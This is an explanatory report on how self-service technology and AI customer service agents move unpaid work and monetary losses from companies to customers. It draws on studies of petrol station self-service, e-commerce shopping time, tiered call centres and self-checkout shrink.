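# Automated service and the work and losses it shifts onto customers

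## What self-service and AI service replace, and who bears the cost

Self-service technology is any machine or program with which customers complete a task that staff used to do for them, such as a petrol pump, cash machine, supermarket self-checkout or phone menu. An AI service agent is an AI system that talks with customers and answers them, acts on their account or passes them to a person. Companies adopt both largely because staff cost money, and customers often gain too, through lower prices, longer hours or shorter queues. But customers may also take on shifted work, which is unpaid effort that moves to them from a company's staff. Some writers call it shadow work or customer labour. A company's accounts include the staff time it pays for but not the time its customers spend, so a recorded saving can be partly a real saving and partly a transfer of work to customers.

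Suppose a customer finds a $40 charge on her phone bill for a service she never ordered, and wants the money back. Who handles each step of the refund depends on whether a person, a phone menu or an AI service agent answers.

| Step | Person | Phone menu | AI service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the charge, find the account details | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Get through | Customer waits in a queue | Customer works through the options, then often waits as well | Customer opens a chat or calls, usually with no queue |
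| Turn the complaint into a category the company uses | Clerk, by asking questions | Customer, by pressing keys | AI agent, by asking questions; customer rephrases if it misunderstands |
| Look up the bill | Clerk | Clerk, once the menu has put the call through | AI agent |
| Decide on the refund | Clerk, or a manager above a set amount | Clerk or manager | AI agent within set limits, otherwise a person |
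| Pay it and correct the record | Clerk | Clerk | AI agent, or a person |
| Check that the money arrived, start again if not | Customer | Customer | Customer |

A phone menu does very little of the clerk's job. It removes only the sorting, by making callers sort their own calls. An AI agent handles the request itself, which took most of the clerk's time. If it gets a refund right, the customer does less than she would with a clerk, because she doesn't have to wait. If it gets the refund wrong, she has to explain the charge twice, which adds to the work she already had.

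A handoff is the transfer of a customer from an AI service agent to a person, and how well it serves the customer depends largely on how much of the conversation is passed on. *Customer Service Operations* (2026), a study of how companies combine help pages, chatbots and staff, includes an online survey in which people showed a strong aversion to the "cold transfer", where the new person knows nothing of what came before. A cold transfer puts the customer back in the situation described in the third row of the table.

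A California act, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. When a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes or give her an appointment within one business day. The act uses "customer service agent" only for a human and calls the software a "customer service chatbot". PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2027. It also reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges its clients for conversations that a human finishes.

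### From the petrol pump to the AI agent

Shops handed work to their customers long before computers. In 1900, grocery clerks fetched each item from the shelves. In 1916, Clarence Saunders opened the first Piggly Wiggly in Memphis, Tennessee, and let shoppers fetch their own. The supermarkets of the 1930s went further. They offered low prices and dropped free delivery and credit, according to the economist Walter Oi's *Productivity in the Distributive Trades* (1992).

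Petrol stations also moved to self-service, slowly at first. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, trace the self-service pump to a Los Angeles station in 1947, but by one estimate only 1% of American stations had such pumps in 1969. The share of stations with some self-service then rose from 8% in 1972 to 80% in 1997. New Jersey and Oregon had banned the pumps around 1950, and supporters of such bans generally cited safety and jobs. Where self-service was legal, the oil shocks of the 1970s probably helped it spread, because expensive fuel made drivers more willing to fill their own tanks for even a small discount. Attendants had also checked the oil and belts, but customers did not have to take on all of that work, because newer cars needed fewer checks.

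Cash machines arrived in the late 1960s, phone menus spread from the 1970s, and self-checkout reached supermarkets in the 1980s. Web help pages came with the internet. According to Gallup, banks were driving customers away from branches and toward phones, machines and websites because each transaction cost less there. Scripted chatbots came next. They were help pages in conversational form, matching a typed question to a stored answer. If a customer asked about a $40 charge, most could only describe the refund policy.

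AI agents that can look up a record and change it are recent. The payments company Klarna launched an AI assistant in 2024 that handles queries about refunds, disputes and invoice errors, among others, according to an announcement carried by FF News. AWS's *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (November 2025) described agents that look up an order, process the refund and update the customer's record without a human. A year later, PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (30 November 2026) reported three more capabilities in the same product line. The research paper *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes a move from AI that assists staff to AI that performs the service itself, while people handle escalations and repair its failures.

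Basker and colleagues distinguish true automation, which reduces the labour a task needs, from customer-employee substitution, which replaces employees' labour, which statisticians observe, with customers' labour, which they do not. Companies turned to substitution because machines could not see, listen or adapt, so the task still needed a person, and the customer was the only one certain to be there. An AI agent that can understand a complaint and issue a refund removes much of that need, so it can be true automation, which the petrol pump and the phone menu never were. Whether a given deployment achieves this or works like a more polite phone menu depends largely on what the company lets the agent do.

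### Customer cost and company cost

To compare deployments it helps to put a number on each side. The customer's cost of one problem or purchase is

C = v × T + L + ΔP

where v is the value of one minute of the customer's time, T is the number of minutes she spends until the problem is solved, L is the money she can expect to lose, and ΔP is the change in price that came with the new system. T includes time on hold and every repeat contact (a return about the same problem). L includes refunds that never come and wrong charges that nobody corrects. ΔP is negative when the price falls. A price change touches every purchase and a problem touches few, so the two need a common base: if customers make a hundred purchases for every problem, a cut of one cent per purchase counts as a dollar per problem.

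Oi presents an earlier version of this formula, a 1982 model by Isaac Ehrlich and Lawrence Fisher in which the "full price" of a good is P* = P + Vt, where P is the shelf price, V is the value of the shopper's time, and t is the time that buying takes. The customer cost adds the risk of losing money, which matters little when buying a tin of soup but a lot when disputing a bill.

L is also needed because a customer who gives up after ten minutes has a low T. Judged on time alone, a system that wears people out would look efficient, and the problem shows up only in the $40 she never got back. Time is also hard to value because v differs between people. Oi notes that everyone pays the same price, but the implicit cost of shopping varies between buyers. A change can therefore help a hurried commuter and hurt someone who struggles with the screen.

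Customer service by human staff also took up customers' time. *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019), an article about research in call centres, puts the average time Americans spend in phone queues at 13 hours a year, and cites a 2010 study in which a third of complaining customers had to call at least twice. It is fairer to compare an AI agent with this record than with an ideal clerk who answers immediately.

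The company's cost of the same problem or purchase can stand beside the customer's:

K = w × M + A + S

Here w is the cost of a staff minute, M is the number of staff minutes, A is the cost of the machine or software, and S is what the company pays out or loses, such as refunds and stolen goods. Unlike wages, A may barely rise as the company handles more inquiries. *Customer Service Operations* describes chatbots that have a fixed development cost, need minimal upkeep and can handle a virtually unlimited number of inquiries. Each extra conversation with such a chatbot costs the company almost nothing, so the company has a strong incentive to send it as many problems as possible. That incentive is weaker when the vendor charges by the conversation.

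### Why a lower total can leave customers worse off

Write T₀, L₀ and K₀ for the old system and T₁, L₁ and K₁ for the new one. Customers gain if

v × (T₁ − T₀) + (L₁ − L₀) + ΔP < 0

and the company gains if K₁ − K₀ < ΔP, that is, if its costs fall by more than its price does. Now add the two sides together to get the change in total cost. The price drops out, because a dollar off the price is a dollar the company forgoes:

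change in total = v × (T₁ − T₀) + (L₁ − L₀) + (K₁ − K₀)

The total can fall while the customer loses. If a system saves the company three dollars a problem but takes two dollars' worth of the customer's extra time, the total falls by one dollar, and the customer is two dollars worse off unless the price comes down. When a company withholds a $40 refund, the customer's L rises by $40 and the company's S falls by $40. The total does not change, although the company's books show a saving.

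Both the company and the customer gain when the machine is quicker for the customer, or when the company passes on enough of its savings to make up for the customer's extra work. A cash machine at midnight is an example of the first, and the early supermarket is probably an example of the second. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, claims that AI service is quicker for customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) quotes him describing an AI that answers at once, makes no mistakes, never transfers the caller and settles the matter in a single call. The committee's own analysis holds that chatbots save companies money but waste consumers' time on problems a person could settle in five minutes. Neither Altman nor the committee measures the time customers spend. Altman also assumes that the AI has the authority to act, which the company would have to give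 it.

A company gains at its customers' expense when its savings come out of their time or money. *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (Dukes and Zhu, 2019) makes the best-known argument that some firms do this on purpose. Many call centres have two levels. First-level staff may offer little or nothing, and a caller who wants more must go through further hassle to reach a manager. Some callers decide that the refund is not worth it, and the company keeps the money. *Why is customer service so bad?* describes an Indian call centre whose first-level staff could not give refunds for the language-learning products it served. Callers who insisted were told to ring the American headquarters in business hours. Many people would give up on recovering a $40 charge rather than make that second call.

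Dukes and Zhu's model shows when such a structure is profitable, and their article adds interviews with call centre managers, but neither establishes how common the motive is. The tiers also have an honest use in the model, since the same hassle discourages people with false claims. The logic carries over fairly easily to software, because an AI agent that cannot give refunds, placed in front of a person who is hard to reach, is a two-level call centre.

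Competition is customers' main protection against having work and losses shifted onto them. In the Ehrlich and Fisher model, competing shops must have the same full price, which includes the customer's time, so a shop that takes more of that time has to charge less. But in Oi's version, this protects only customers on the borderline between two shops. A shop can raise the full price somewhat for customers who live close to it without losing them. *Why is customer service so bad?* argues similarly that airlines, cable and telephone companies with few rivals may find it worthwhile to alienate angry customers and save on refunds.

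Automated service can also leave both the customer and the company worse off. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, notes that service failures often bring customers back, which takes more of their time and gives the company more work. Knowledge at Wharton lists theft and customer friction among the unintended consequences that have led retailers to rethink self-checkout. In *Automation and New Tasks*, the economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) call the milder cases "so-so technologies", which displace workers but barely improve productivity. They gave automated customer service as an example because most people thought it was poor. That was a fair judgment of the phone menus and scripted bots of 2019, but it is weak evidence about AI agents that can issue refunds.

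Automation can also benefit customers at the company's expense. Companies seldom choose this outcome, but customers may bring it about. PYMNTS's *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (2026) describes an AI that calls businesses and negotiates bills for paying subscribers, who remain legally responsible for the calls. If it works, customers spend less time dealing with the company, whose staff may spend longer on the phone.

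### Shrink, customer losses and shifted work

People who complain about self-checkout or chatbots tend to run three different costs together, and they land in different places.

Shrink is stock that a shop loses to theft, error or damage, usually given as a share of sales. Retailers often report changes in shrink in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A shopper who walks out with an unscanned steak adds only to the shop's shrink. The company bears this cost of automation at first, and other customers bear part of it later if the shop raises prices or locks up the steaks.

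Customer losses, the L in the formula, include the $40 that stays on the bill and the item that a self-checkout charged twice without anyone noticing. The company may gain the same amount the customer loses, so it has less reason to look for these errors than for shrink.

Shifted work is about effort, and it is easy to overcount because it does not always take customers extra time. Brookings' *Black Friday shopping season sheds light on self checkout* gives a plain example, quoting a cashier whose customer refused to scan his own shopping because he did not work there. A driver at a full-service pump also spent minutes at the station, sitting in the car. When he fills the tank himself, he does new work but may spend no more time there, and he may even leave sooner because he no longer waits for an attendant. The customer's time, T, can therefore stay flat or fall while shifted work rises.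 A careful estimate would put a higher v on a minute spent holding the nozzle in the rain than on one spent listening to the radio. Official productivity figures leave out the driver's work, though Basker and colleagues estimate that it made up about a quarter of the labour at self-service stations.

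## How self-service moves work from staff to customers

When drivers began to fill their own tanks, they took over a job that attendants had been paid to do. Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest who wrote against industrial institutions, called this kind of unpaid effort shadow work in a 1981 book of that title, decades before economists measured it. In his account, a wage economy depends on a wide range of such work, including housework, shopping, commuting and cramming for exams, which people must do before its goods and jobs are any use to them. He distinguished it from subsistence work, such as growing vegetables to eat at home, which feeds a household directly.

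Craig Lambert, a former editor at *Harvard Magazine*, applied the term more directly to commerce in his own *Shadow Work* (2015). He uses it for the unpaid jobs that people do for businesses and other organisations, such as pumping fuel, scanning groceries and booking their own travel. The book mostly lists examples, and it leaves open how many hours of work moved to customers and what they got in return.

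The customer-employee substitution that Basker and colleagues describe is narrower because it covers only tasks that staff once did. Researchers can therefore measure the work by comparing how many staff a business needs with and without its customers' help. Basker and colleagues also drop the assumption that the work is always an imposition. They cite some evidence that customers who help produce a service grow attached to it and end up happier despite the effort. They also note that work moves the other way, as when ready meals and home delivery shift cooking and shopping from households to paid staff.

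### Counting the driver's work

Petrol stations are a good place to measure this shift because either an attendant or the customer has to pump the fuel. Every five years, the US Census of Retail Trade collected data on stations' employees, pumps, and gallons sold with and without an attendant. Basker and colleagues had about 152,700 usable returns from 1977, 1982, 1987 and 1992, covering roughly a third of the country's stations each time.

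The census did not ask how many of a station's employees were attendants, and some of them repaired cars, ran a shop or kept the books. The economists had to infer the number. They did so with a production function, an equation that links what a business puts in to what comes out:

G = γ × min(L / α, K, C)

G is the number of gallons a station sells in the few minutes one fill-up takes, γ is the number of gallons an average customer buys, L is the number of attendants at work, K is the number of pumps and C is the number of cars. The "min" means that the scarcest input limits sales. For example, six cars can't fill up at four pumps at once. The important quantity is α, the number of attendants each car needs, which has separate values for full service and self-service. If the self-service value were zero, self-service pumps would need no attendants. If the two values were equal, the drivers'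 work would save the station no labor.

To estimate how many attendants gas stations need for full service and self-service, Basker and colleagues assumed a purchase of 10.5 gallons, four minutes per car and a 34-hour week. At that rate, an attendant who was never idle could serve cars buying 278,460 gallons a year. They then used regressions to estimate how many more people a station employed for each additional 278,460 gallons it sold at each kind of pump, controlling for shops, repair bays, ownership and lasting differences between stations. Their preferred estimates are 1.58 attendants for full service and about 1.22 for self-service. A station selling 700,000 gallons a year would need about four attendants with full service and three with self-service, where drivers do the work of the fourth attendant.

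That is the source of the "about a quarter" in the paper's headline result, but the estimate is imprecise. Across versions of the regression, the ratio of the two values runs from 1.2 to 2.1, so the saving in attendants could be from a sixth to a half. Full service took significantly more staff per gallon in every version. The figure also covers only part of the work drivers do today, because most of the sample predates card readers at the pump, when self-service stations still needed someone to take the money.

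Drivers also put in fewer hours than the stations saved. By the paper's figures, an average pump was in use for only about two hours a day, and a full-service station had to pay attendants while they waited for cars. Drivers work only while getting their own fuel. Basker and colleagues accept that true productivity may have risen for this reason, but they cannot estimate the increase with their model because it assumes a steady flow of cars.

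The economists object to the size of the measured rise in productivity. Official productivity divides output by paid labour alone, so gallons per employee go up when drivers take over work, even if each gallon takes as much total work as before. To estimate the error at stations without a shop or repair bay, the economists marked self-service gallons down by 23%, the estimated gap in staffing between self-service and full-service pumps. The ordinary and adjusted measures differed by 7.5% in 1977 and by 20% in 1992, after self-service had spread. By this estimate, uncounted customer work inflated gallons per worker by a further 12.5 percentage points over those fifteen years. Measuring output in dollars instead of gallons corrects only part of the error, since full service cost about 7% more at the pump but needed about 30% more labour.

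Total employment at places that sold petrol rose despite the shift to self-service, from about 721,000 in 1977 to 817,000 in 1992, because stations grew, opened for longer and added convenience stores. But the share of station workers who described themselves as attendants fell from about 46% in 1979 to 27% in 1992.

### When shoppers' hours fell

Customers' unpaid work can also shrink. In *Pre-Pandemic Retail and Warehouse Productivity and Hours Growth, and Post-Pandemic Implications*, Mandel (2020) measured this work as the time people spent buying goods, including research and travel, but left out groceries, fuel and restaurant food. He used the American Time Use Survey, which asks people to account for everything they did the previous day. The average fell 27%, from 2.78 hours a week in 2007 to 2.03 in 2018, while real spending on goods per head rose by about a quarter.

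Americans spent 10.5 billion fewer hours shopping in 2018 than they would have at the 2007 rate, or about 39 hours less each. Mandel valued those hours at $42.30 each, the average hourly compensation in American business, for a total of $444 billion. He attributes the time saved to e-commerce. Shoppers used to drive to the store, find the goods, queue and carry them home. Now warehouse staff pick and pack the goods, and couriers deliver them. In his account, e-commerce moves work from households back to paid staff, the reverse of what self-service pumps did.

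The fall in shopping time is well outside the survey's margin of error, but Mandel's own figures for paid work suggest that most of the hours did not move to staff. Paid hours in shops, courier firms and warehouses together rose by only about 1 billion between 2007 and 2019, as warehouses and couriers added 1.4 billion and shops lost more than 0.4 billion. Over nearly the same period, total unpaid hours fell by something like 7 billion, even though the population grew. Paid hours per head declined. So most of the work customers stopped doing was eliminated, as one would expect when a single van replaces many separate car trips. That is better for customers and for the economy than a simple transfer would have been.

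It is harder to say how much of the fall in shopping time e-commerce caused. Online orders made up only about 10% of retail sales in 2019, according to Quartz's *Americans are spending way less time shopping*, and more than a third of the fall Mandel reports had happened by 2010. The survey may also miss some online shopping. According to the technical note to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026), it records only a person's main activity, so someone who compares shoes on her phone while watching television will usually count as watching television. Some of the lost hours were probably pleasant. Mandel acknowledges that trying on clothes can be fun, but he treats all shopping time as work.

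The $444 billion estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to an hour. Mandel's $42.30 is what an employer pays for an average hour of work, including benefits and before tax. Few people could have earned that much by working in their free time. The right figure also seems to change with the economy. Nevo and Wong (2015), in *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Time and Market Goods*, studied the grocery records of about 113,000 American households and found that they used coupons, sales and cheaper brands more during the recession, even though doing so saved them less than before. Nevo and Wong inferred that the value households put on their own time fell by 14–26% in 2008–2010.

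Another approach is to value the work at what a business would pay someone to do it. In Basker and colleagues' data, petrol station workers earned about $270 (in 1992 dollars) for a week of about 34 hours, or around $14 an hour in 2018 prices. The table applies these values to Mandel's 10.5 billion hours.

| Value of an hour | Basis | Worth of 10.5 billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| $42.30 | Average business compensation, as in Mandel | $444 billion |
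| $36.40 | The same, less 14% | $382 billion |
| $31.30 | The same, less 26% | $329 billion |
| About $14 | Petrol station pay, from Basker and colleagues | About $150 billion |

The rows with percentage cuts are only a sensitivity test, because Nevo and Wong estimated a change over time, not the gap between wages and the value of leisure. Even the bottom row is a large sum. But all four rows are gross figures, and a full estimate of the cost to customers would subtract what shoppers pay for pickers and drivers through prices and delivery fees.

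Newer survey figures suggest the decline has continued, but more slowly. Quartz put shopping for consumer goods at about 12 hours a month in 2003 and 10 in 2018. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Time spent in detailed primary activities* gives 0.30 hours a day for 2025, or about 9 hours a month, for what appears to be the same category. These figures exclude travel. They include groceries, so they can't be used to extend Mandel's series, and the 2025 survey is missing six weeks because of a government shutdown.

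Mandel left out groceries and fuel, trades in which customers had long done most of the work themselves, because the time people spent buying them did not decline between 2007 and 2018. His results are therefore compatible with those of Basker and colleagues. Drivers kept doing the work they had taken on at the pump, while people made many fewer trips to buy televisions and shoes.

### Whether lower prices paid drivers for the work

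Petrol also offers the best evidence on price pass-through, the share of a company's saving that reaches customers as lower prices. At first sight, drivers who pumped their own fuel gained more than stations saved. Basker and colleagues estimated the price difference from a change in a national survey of city prices. In 1982 the survey switched from recording full-service petrol to recording self-service petrol where it was available, while a government price series kept combining the two. The sudden gap that opened between the two series implies that full service cost about 7% more. A station that switched one pump to self-service gave up between $5,740 and $10,740 a year in revenue to save about $1,680 in wages.

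Stations were probably charging extra to people who insisted on an attendant, since it would be odd for them to give self-service drivers a discount several times larger than the stations' own savings. Shepard (1989), in *Price Discrimination and Retail Configuration*, used station prices to confirm that this kind of price discrimination happens even where many stations compete. Part of the 7% was therefore a mark-up on full service rather than a discount for self-service. Measuring what drivers gained requires comparing places that allow self-service with places that forbid it.

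Johnson and Romeo (2000), in *The Impact Of Self-Service Bans In The Retail Gasoline Market*, estimated how much self-service New Jersey and Oregon would have had without their bans. By 1992, they were the only states that still had bans. The paper concluded that the bans raised retail margins by 3 to 5 cents a gallon. The bans did little to protect small stations, although that was one of their stated aims.

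A cleaner test became possible when Oregon allowed self-service at all hours in some rural counties from January 2018. *Self-Service Bans and Gasoline Prices* (Melo, 2023) compares price changes in Oregon's small counties with those in its larger ones, where the ban stayed, using daily station prices for 2016–2019 from GasBuddy, an app for looking up fuel prices. The price fell by 4.4 cents a gallon where self-service became legal. Melo estimates that a household with three drivers would save about $90 a year. The true effect of ending a ban may be somewhat larger, because the small counties had already allowed self-service at night. Melo also expects bigger savings in cities and in New Jersey, where labour costs more, but nobody has tested that. A former head of the New Jersey station owners' association predicted savings of 15 cents a gallon or more.

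The economist Scott (2007), however, argued in *Fill'er Up* that the bans in both states made good sense and need not raise prices. New Jersey's petrol has often been cheaper than its neighbours', but states also differ in taxes and supply. A comparison of price changes within one state is much less affected by those differences.

Basker and colleagues' figures imply that self-service saved stations about 1.8 cents a gallon in wages in 1992 dollars, or a little over 3 cents in 2018 prices. Oregon's price cut of 4.4 cents was at least that large, which suggests that most of the saving reached drivers. The comparison is rough, since later pumps take cards and probably save more labour than those of the 1980s.

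An average American bought 656 gallons in 2015, so a driver who saves 4.4 cents a gallon saves about $29 a year. Using the 10.5 gallons and four minutes per fill-up that Basker and colleagues assume, she would fill up about 62 times and spend roughly four hours at it. She would have spent much the same time sitting in the car at a full-service pump, so she gives up comfort rather than four hours worth more than $170 at $42.30 an hour. She saves about $7 for each hour of pumping, so she gains if she would accept less than that to stand at the pump instead of sitting down. Many drivers would, though others would want more, particularly in an Oregon winter or with a bad hip.

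European stations have since removed the cashier as well. Soetevent and Bruzikas (2018), in *The impact of process innovation on prices*, followed 2,934 Dutch stations from 2005 to 2013. They matched each station that went unstaffed with a similar one that did not, and compared prices for about six months before and after the change. Prices at the newly unstaffed stations fell by 1.7–3.2% in the week of the change and stayed lower. The gross retail margin was about 12%. Stations within a kilometre cut their prices by about 0.27%, and those within two kilometres by 0.19%. Some of the larger price cuts may reflect a shop closing at the same time, but stations without a shop also cut their prices by 2.1 to 3.5 eurocents a litre.

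These drivers were already pumping their own fuel. Paying at a card reader instead of walking to the till and queuing saved most of them time as well as money. This is one of the clearest cases of self-service being both cheaper to run and better for most users. The exceptions are people who cannot manage the pump alone. Four Spanish regions required stations to have at least one employee on site because of worries about disabled drivers, safety and jobs. The Spanish competition authority, CNMC (2019), opposed such rules and estimated that automatic stations had saved consumers in the Madrid region between €15 million and €24 million from 2012 to 2016 by pushing down prices at other stations.

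Oregon legalised self-service fuel across the whole state in August 2023. Station owners told legislators that the reason was a shortage of workers more than a wish to cut prices (Selsky, 2023, *'It's about time'*). A union for workers at grocery store fuel stations called the law a cash grab and expected stations to lay people off. Under the law, stations may make at most half of their pumps self-service, must keep someone available to serve customers, and must charge the same price at both kinds of pump (Reiley, 2023, *HB 2426 A Staff Measure Summary*).

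That last rule means an Oregon driver who does the work gets no discount for it. Marie Dodds of AAA Oregon/Idaho, a motoring organisation, cited the rule in East Oregonian's *AAA* (2023) when she predicted that the law would not bring down prices. The rule doesn't guarantee that, because a station that saves on wages could still cut the price at all its pumps to draw customers from a rival. There does not seem to be a published study of Oregon's prices after 2023, so the question is open.

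The single-price rule also has a good purpose, since it spares elderly drivers who need an attendant from paying extra for one. Oregon's legislators had defended the old ban partly by arguing that full service costs much more in states that allow self-service, which is the mark-up that Shepard documented. Under a single price, drivers who serve themselves bear part of the cost of attendants. Whether this is fair is a political question, but passing all the savings on to the drivers who do the work is not the only reasonable aim. New Jersey still bans self-service, and the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *The Odd Staying Power of NJ Filling Station Attendants* (2026) predicts no change in the foreseeable future.

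Fuel is close to the best case for pass-through because the product is the same everywhere, the price is on a sign by the road, and there is often another station nearby. Stolper (2017), in *Who Bears the Burden of Energy Taxes?*, found that Spanish stations passed on nearly all of a fuel tax on average, but that the share varied a good deal with local market conditions. The savings from a supermarket self-checkout or an airline's check-in kiosk may not reach customers as fully.

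### Why a company may choose service that costs customers more than it saves

A company can shift work to its customers without wishing them harm, simply by comparing its own costs. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, a company automates a task as soon as a machine does it more cheaply than a worker. A small cost advantage is enough to displace the worker, but the productivity gain is only as large as that advantage. They call such machines "so-so technologies", and the small gain explains why these machines create little new demand for workers elsewhere.

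The company's comparison leaves out the customer's time, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a call costs $5.00 with a clerk and $4.80 with a phone menu, and the menu takes two more minutes of the customer's time, worth 25 cents a minute. The company saves 20 cents, but the customer loses 50 cents' worth of time. Acemoglu and Restrepo would see a technology that barely helps, but it does net harm once the customer's time is included. A technology can also do net harm when the company overestimates its saving, for example because shrink turns out to be higher at self-checkouts.

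Basker and colleagues' data fit the idea that wages drive decisions to adopt self-service. Stations gave more of their pumps to self-service where the state minimum wage was higher. But the self-service pump was probably better than a "so-so technology", since it cut out the time attendants spent waiting and drivers got a lower price.

Companies can also use customer service to reduce payouts, a motive that petrol stations never had. In Dukes and Zhu's model of two-level call centres, a customer persists only if the extra money she expects is worth more to her than the trouble of getting it, which they call the hassle cost. The company can therefore pay out less by increasing the trouble, without refusing anyone outright.

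In an invented example, a hundred customers each find a wrong charge of $40. Sixty of them spend half an hour getting through to a manager and get their money back. If their time is worth $20 an hour, that costs them $600 altogether. The other forty give up and lose $1,600, which the company keeps, less whatever it pays managers to take the sixty calls. Customers lose $2,200 in total, which is more than the company gains, but the system is still profitable for the company.

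But if some of the claims are false, part of the $1,600 is money the company never owed, and honest customers benefit if lower losses hold prices down. *Why is customer service so bad?* gives the example of a shop that makes customers bring in a faulty laptop, which stops people who are lying about the fault. Requiring proof is a better defence than making people wait, because it separates true claims from false ones, while a long wait discourages anyone who is short of time.

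The burden may also fall unevenly. The same article cites research in which women, African Americans and Latinos faced more hassle from customer service. If that pattern holds, a tiered system would pay them less on average for the same complaint, even if no one at the company intended it.

Dukes and Zhu looked at incentives in the service departments of more than a dozen companies in finance, technology and travel. But Zhu told the Star Tribune (*"Your call is important to us"*) that they had relied on anecdotes and published reports and had not measured service across industries.

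The usual reply is that customers who feel cheated will leave. Suppose each customer in the example above brings in a profit of $100 a year and would otherwise have stayed three more years. Each departure then costs the company $300, so if six of the hundred leave over the $40, the company loses money on the whole arrangement. Six is a small number, so the reply is strong where customers can leave easily, and stronger if those who leave tell their friends.

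Companies have less reason to treat customers well when those customers have nowhere better to go. Dukes and Zhu use this to explain why airlines, cable companies and internet providers regularly come out badly in surveys of frustrated customers. They also mention United Airlines, which lost no noticeable market share after a 2017 video showed a passenger being violently removed from a flight. These examples fit the explanation, but they don't isolate the effect of competition. Airlines and cable companies may also frustrate people because their service is complicated and often goes wrong.

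When customers learn what service they will get matters as much as the number of rivals. A driver sees the price and the type of pump before she stops, and she stops every week or so. If a station asks too much of her, she can drive on, and in the Dutch data, rivals react to a price cut a kilometre away. Before signing a contract, hardly anyone knows how a phone company handles refunds, and most customers will never need to find out. A company that treats complaints badly can use the savings to help keep its advertised price low, which attracts customers who don't know about the difference. Competition on price can then encourage bad service.

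Customers also cannot avoid self-service by switching companies once every rival has adopted it. By 1992 full service had almost disappeared from American petrol stations, so drivers outside New Jersey and Oregon who wanted an attendant had few places left to go. This was surely partly because most drivers would not pay extra for an attendant, and the change caused them no problems. But it forced self-service on the minority who could not manage the pump.

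## Losses at self-checkout and who ends up paying for them

Unlike a petrol pump, which measures every litre a driver takes, a self-checkout records only what the shopper scans, so customers have to get the bill right as well as do the scanning. Some goods leave the shop unpaid for because of theft, mistakes or failed card payments. Honest shoppers may pay for these losses through higher prices, and the shop's precautions against further losses also take up their time and sometimes embarrass them.

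### How goods leave without payment

The most common loss is the missed scan, in which an item goes into the bag without its barcode registering. In a product look-up error, the shopper weighs loose goods and picks the wrong name from a menu, such as onions for grapes. Barcode switching, which is rarely accidental, means scanning a cheap product's barcode to ring up a more expensive one. In a walkaway, the shopper scans the goods but leaves without paying. *Self Checkout*, a guide from ECR Retail Loss, an industry group that commissions research on inventory loss, describes all four.

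The group's *Self-Checkout Loss Report 2026*, by the criminologist Matt Hopkins, covers 39 retailers with combined annual sales of €1 trillion. The first three columns below come from a summary by the University of Leicester, where Hopkins works, and the last column is calculated from them by multiplication.

| Type of loss | Share of self-checkout transactions | Average cost | Cost per 1,000 transactions |
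|---|---|---|---|
| Missed scan | 1–4.8% | €2.50 | €25–€120 |
| Product look-up error | 0.18–0.2% | €1.50 | About €3 |
| Walkaway | Rare | €88 | €88 for each walkaway |

One walkaway costs as much as 35 missed scans, so the frequency of walkaways matters a good deal, but the evidence on it is poor. *Tackling the Self-Checkout "Walkaway" Problem*, a 2025 ECR Retail Loss survey of 18 retailers, found that those that measured walkaways typically put them at 0.3–0.7% of self-checkout sales. Some said walkaways made up 20–30% of their self-checkout losses. If both ranges were typical, self-checkouts would lose at least 1% of the sales they handle, about twice what the 2026 study found. Several retailers admitted they had no reliable data.

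Many walkaways are accidents. A shopper taps her card, the payment fails without her noticing, and she leaves. The trade magazine Convenience Store notes that most systems for detecting missed scans cannot catch this, because the shopper has scanned everything correctly.

Some errors cost the shop nothing on the day. A shopper buying four flavours of cat food at the same price may scan one tin four times. She pays the right total, but the shop's stock records are wrong for all four flavours, so it may run out of one without reordering.

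### How much the machines add to shrink

Beck and Hopkins analysed nearly 12 million shopping trips at four British retailers between 2013 and 2015 and found significantly higher losses from self-checkout and mobile scanning, according to ASIS International's *Crime of Opportunity*. An earlier study, Beck's *Self-Scan Checkouts and Retail Loss* (2011), used retailers' case studies and a survey of employees, and concluded that self-checkout machines had little effect on shrink.

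*Self-Checkout in Retail* (2018), a study of 13 retailers, offers a rule of thumb that each 1% of a store's sales that goes through fixed self-checkout machines (those at the front of the store) adds at least one basis point of shrink. A store with 25% of its sales at these machines should therefore expect at least 0.25 percentage points of extra shrink. The study's grocery baseline was 0.67% of sales, according to Fuels Market News, so this store's shrink would rise to at least 0.92%, an increase of more than a third.

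About half of the rule comes from direct measurement. Video analysis of €72 billion of sales at fixed machines found that missed scans came to 0.44% of those sales, so for each 1% of sales a store moves to the machines, it loses roughly half a basis point of total sales in missed scans alone. The rest of the rule allows for other kinds of loss and is based on comparisons between stores with and without machines. In the grocery case studies, shrink was 33–147% higher in stores with machines, and the highest figure came from stores that did not check the weight of bagged goods. Such comparisons can exaggerate the effect, since a retailer may put its first machines in busy city stores that already had more theft.

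The percentage increase in shrink also depends on the baseline, so reporting it alone gives little idea of how much more money is lost. When half of sales go through self-checkout, the rule adds half a percentage point, which is 75% more shrink on a baseline of 0.67%. Beck (2022), in *Global Study on Self-checkout in Retail*, applied the same rule to a baseline of 1.5%, where half a point is about a third more.

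The 2026 study found that shrink rose by 22% on average in the first year after a store installed the machines. Everseen's *Retail Shrink Statistics* (2026), a page from a company that sells checkout cameras, cites the study for a rise of 0.26 percentage points across eight grocers and 1,300 stores, which implies a starting level of about 1.2%. This before-and-after figure is more convincing than a comparison between different stores, and it suggests the 2018 rule may be a little high. Neerman (2026), in *[Study] Self-checkout registers lead to significantly higher shrinkage*, reports that the machines now take 41% of sales in stores that have them, for which the rule predicts a rise of 0.41 points. But stores in their first year probably put fewer sales through the machines.

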